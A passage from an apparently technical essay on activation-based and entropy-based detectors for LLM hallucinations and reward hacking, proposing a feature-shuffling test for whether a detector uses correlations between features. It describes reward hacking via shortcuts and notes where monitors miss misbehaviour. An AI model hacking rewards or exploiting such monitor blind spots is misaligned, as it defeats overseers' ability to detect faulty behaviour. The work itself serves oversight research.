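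LCF had similar difficulties. Min and colleagues used it to predict which questions three models would get wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58. They suggest that the Mahalanobis distance misses wrong answers because these make the layer scores more spread out without moving their average, but greater spread does raise the average squared distance (D²). A simpler explanation is that the effect is too small, since the spread differed significantly in at most 8 layers of any model. LCF also uses only the prompt, so it may miss hallucinations that develop as the model writes.

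Other detectors use the text as it is generated:

- *D-Score* (2026) puts the activations of all the tokens in a text into a matrix and counts how many of its singular values are large relative to the largest one. This is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially, so it depends on how the coordinates vary together. The study reports a strong signal on two collections of annotated hallucinations. Longer texts have more tokens to spread over different directions, so a user should check the score on texts of similar length.
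- Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average and the maximum entropy of the tokens. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each token. Including the maximum keeps a brief moment of uncertainty from disappearing in the average. On eight sets of questions and ten models, this did better than every other method that needs one pass and no access to activations.
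- *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) measures a distance between distributions of the model's internal vectors, for models that answer from retrieved documents. Its tests of existing methods on Mistral 7B show how unstable the rankings are. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, beat a method called HaloScope by 0.83 to 0.62 on conversational questions and lost by 0.70 to 0.92 on news summaries.
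- *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) treats several existing scores as separate statistical tests and combines their results. This controls the cost of using many thresholds, but it doesn't look for unusual combinations of scores.

There are fewer results on reward hacking. The OLMo 3 result used activations on prompts, before the model had written anything. Haselhorst and colleagues also describe TRACE, a 2026 method that measures how much of a model's written reasoning is needed to obtain the reward. If the first few lines are enough, the model may be exploiting a shortcut. TRACE needs no labelled examples, but it relies on a single well-chosen feature. A joint score could combine such a feature with task difficulty, since obtaining the reward with little reasoning is suspicious mainly when the task is hard.

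### A shuffling test

A designer can check directly whether a detector uses the relations between features. The method is to destroy those relations while leaving every feature's own distribution unchanged:

1. Set aside some clean cases that played no part in fitting the detector.
2. Make a copy of them. In the copy, shuffle the values of each feature among the cases, with a different random order for each feature.
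3. Score the original and the shuffled cases with the same detector, and compute the AUROC with the shuffled cases as anomalies.
4. Do the same with separate thresholds and with the sum of squared z-scores.
5. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the results.

*ADBench* created its dependency anomalies for the same purpose, but had to fit a statistical model first. Shuffling doesn't require a model, and each feature keeps exactly the same values overall.

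In the example with harmfulness and refusal, where the correlation is 0.9, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.76 on shuffled cases, compared with 0.56 for the sum of squares. At the cut-off of 7.4, the Mahalanobis distance flags 41% of the shuffled cases. Many shuffled pairs happen to fit the usual relation, which limits how well it can detect them. Its AUROC falls to 0.55 at a correlation of 0.5 and rises to 0.92 at 0.99. It is therefore more useful to compare the joint score's AUROC with that of the sum of squares than with a perfect 1.

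The test can also show that a rule misses complicated relations. For the chatbot that speaks English and French, half of the shuffled cases are legitimate combinations and half are forbidden. The Mahalanobis distance gives all of them the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Using the distance to the nearest reference case gives an AUROC of 0.75, the highest possible here.

Two precautions make the result easier to interpret. If the reference sample contains distinct groups, such as two languages, the designer should shuffle within each group. Shuffling across groups would mix them, and a detector could pass just by recognising the mixtures. The designer should also shuffle the features in their original form, before any rotation to principal directions. The rotation makes the features uncorrelated, so shuffling afterwards removes only relations that the Mahalanobis distance doesn't measure.

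For LCF, one would shuffle the layer scores of a few hundred clean prompts. If the full Mahalanobis distance did no better than the sum of squares, the correlations between layers would not be improving detection.

### Why passing isn't enough

A detector can pass easily because shuffling breaks every relation at once. Suppose 4,096 features form 2,048 pairs, each with a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling every feature raises the average D² from 4,096 to about 21,600, and the AUROC is practically 1. Shuffling only one feature breaks a single pair, and the AUROC falls to about 0.53. Real misbehaviour may be closer to the second case, so shuffling one feature or a small group at a time would be a useful way to find how many relations must break before the detector responds.

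Real misbehaviour may also leave the relations between features intact. It could push several features further than usual in a direction in which they normally vary together, which the Mahalanobis distance partly discounts, or barely change the chosen features. On the population task, the Mahalanobis distance performed at chance even though Llama followed the faulty rule. Nobody could have predicted this from a good result on shuffled activations. Many shuffled activations are also combinations that no prompt could produce, which may make them easier to detect than any the model would produce itself.

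The test also doesn't measure how often false alarms would occur in use, because its normal cases come from the same source as the reference sample and so include no harmless but unfamiliar text.

A designer who has examples of confirmed misbehaviour can run a more demanding check. They can discard every case, normal or anomalous, that exceeds a limit on any single feature, and then measure how many of the remaining anomalies the joint score catches at the intended FPR. With thousands of features, each limit has to flag far fewer than 1% of normal cases, or almost no cases would be left to test. The quirky models would be a good first test, since the type of name already identifies every anomaly.
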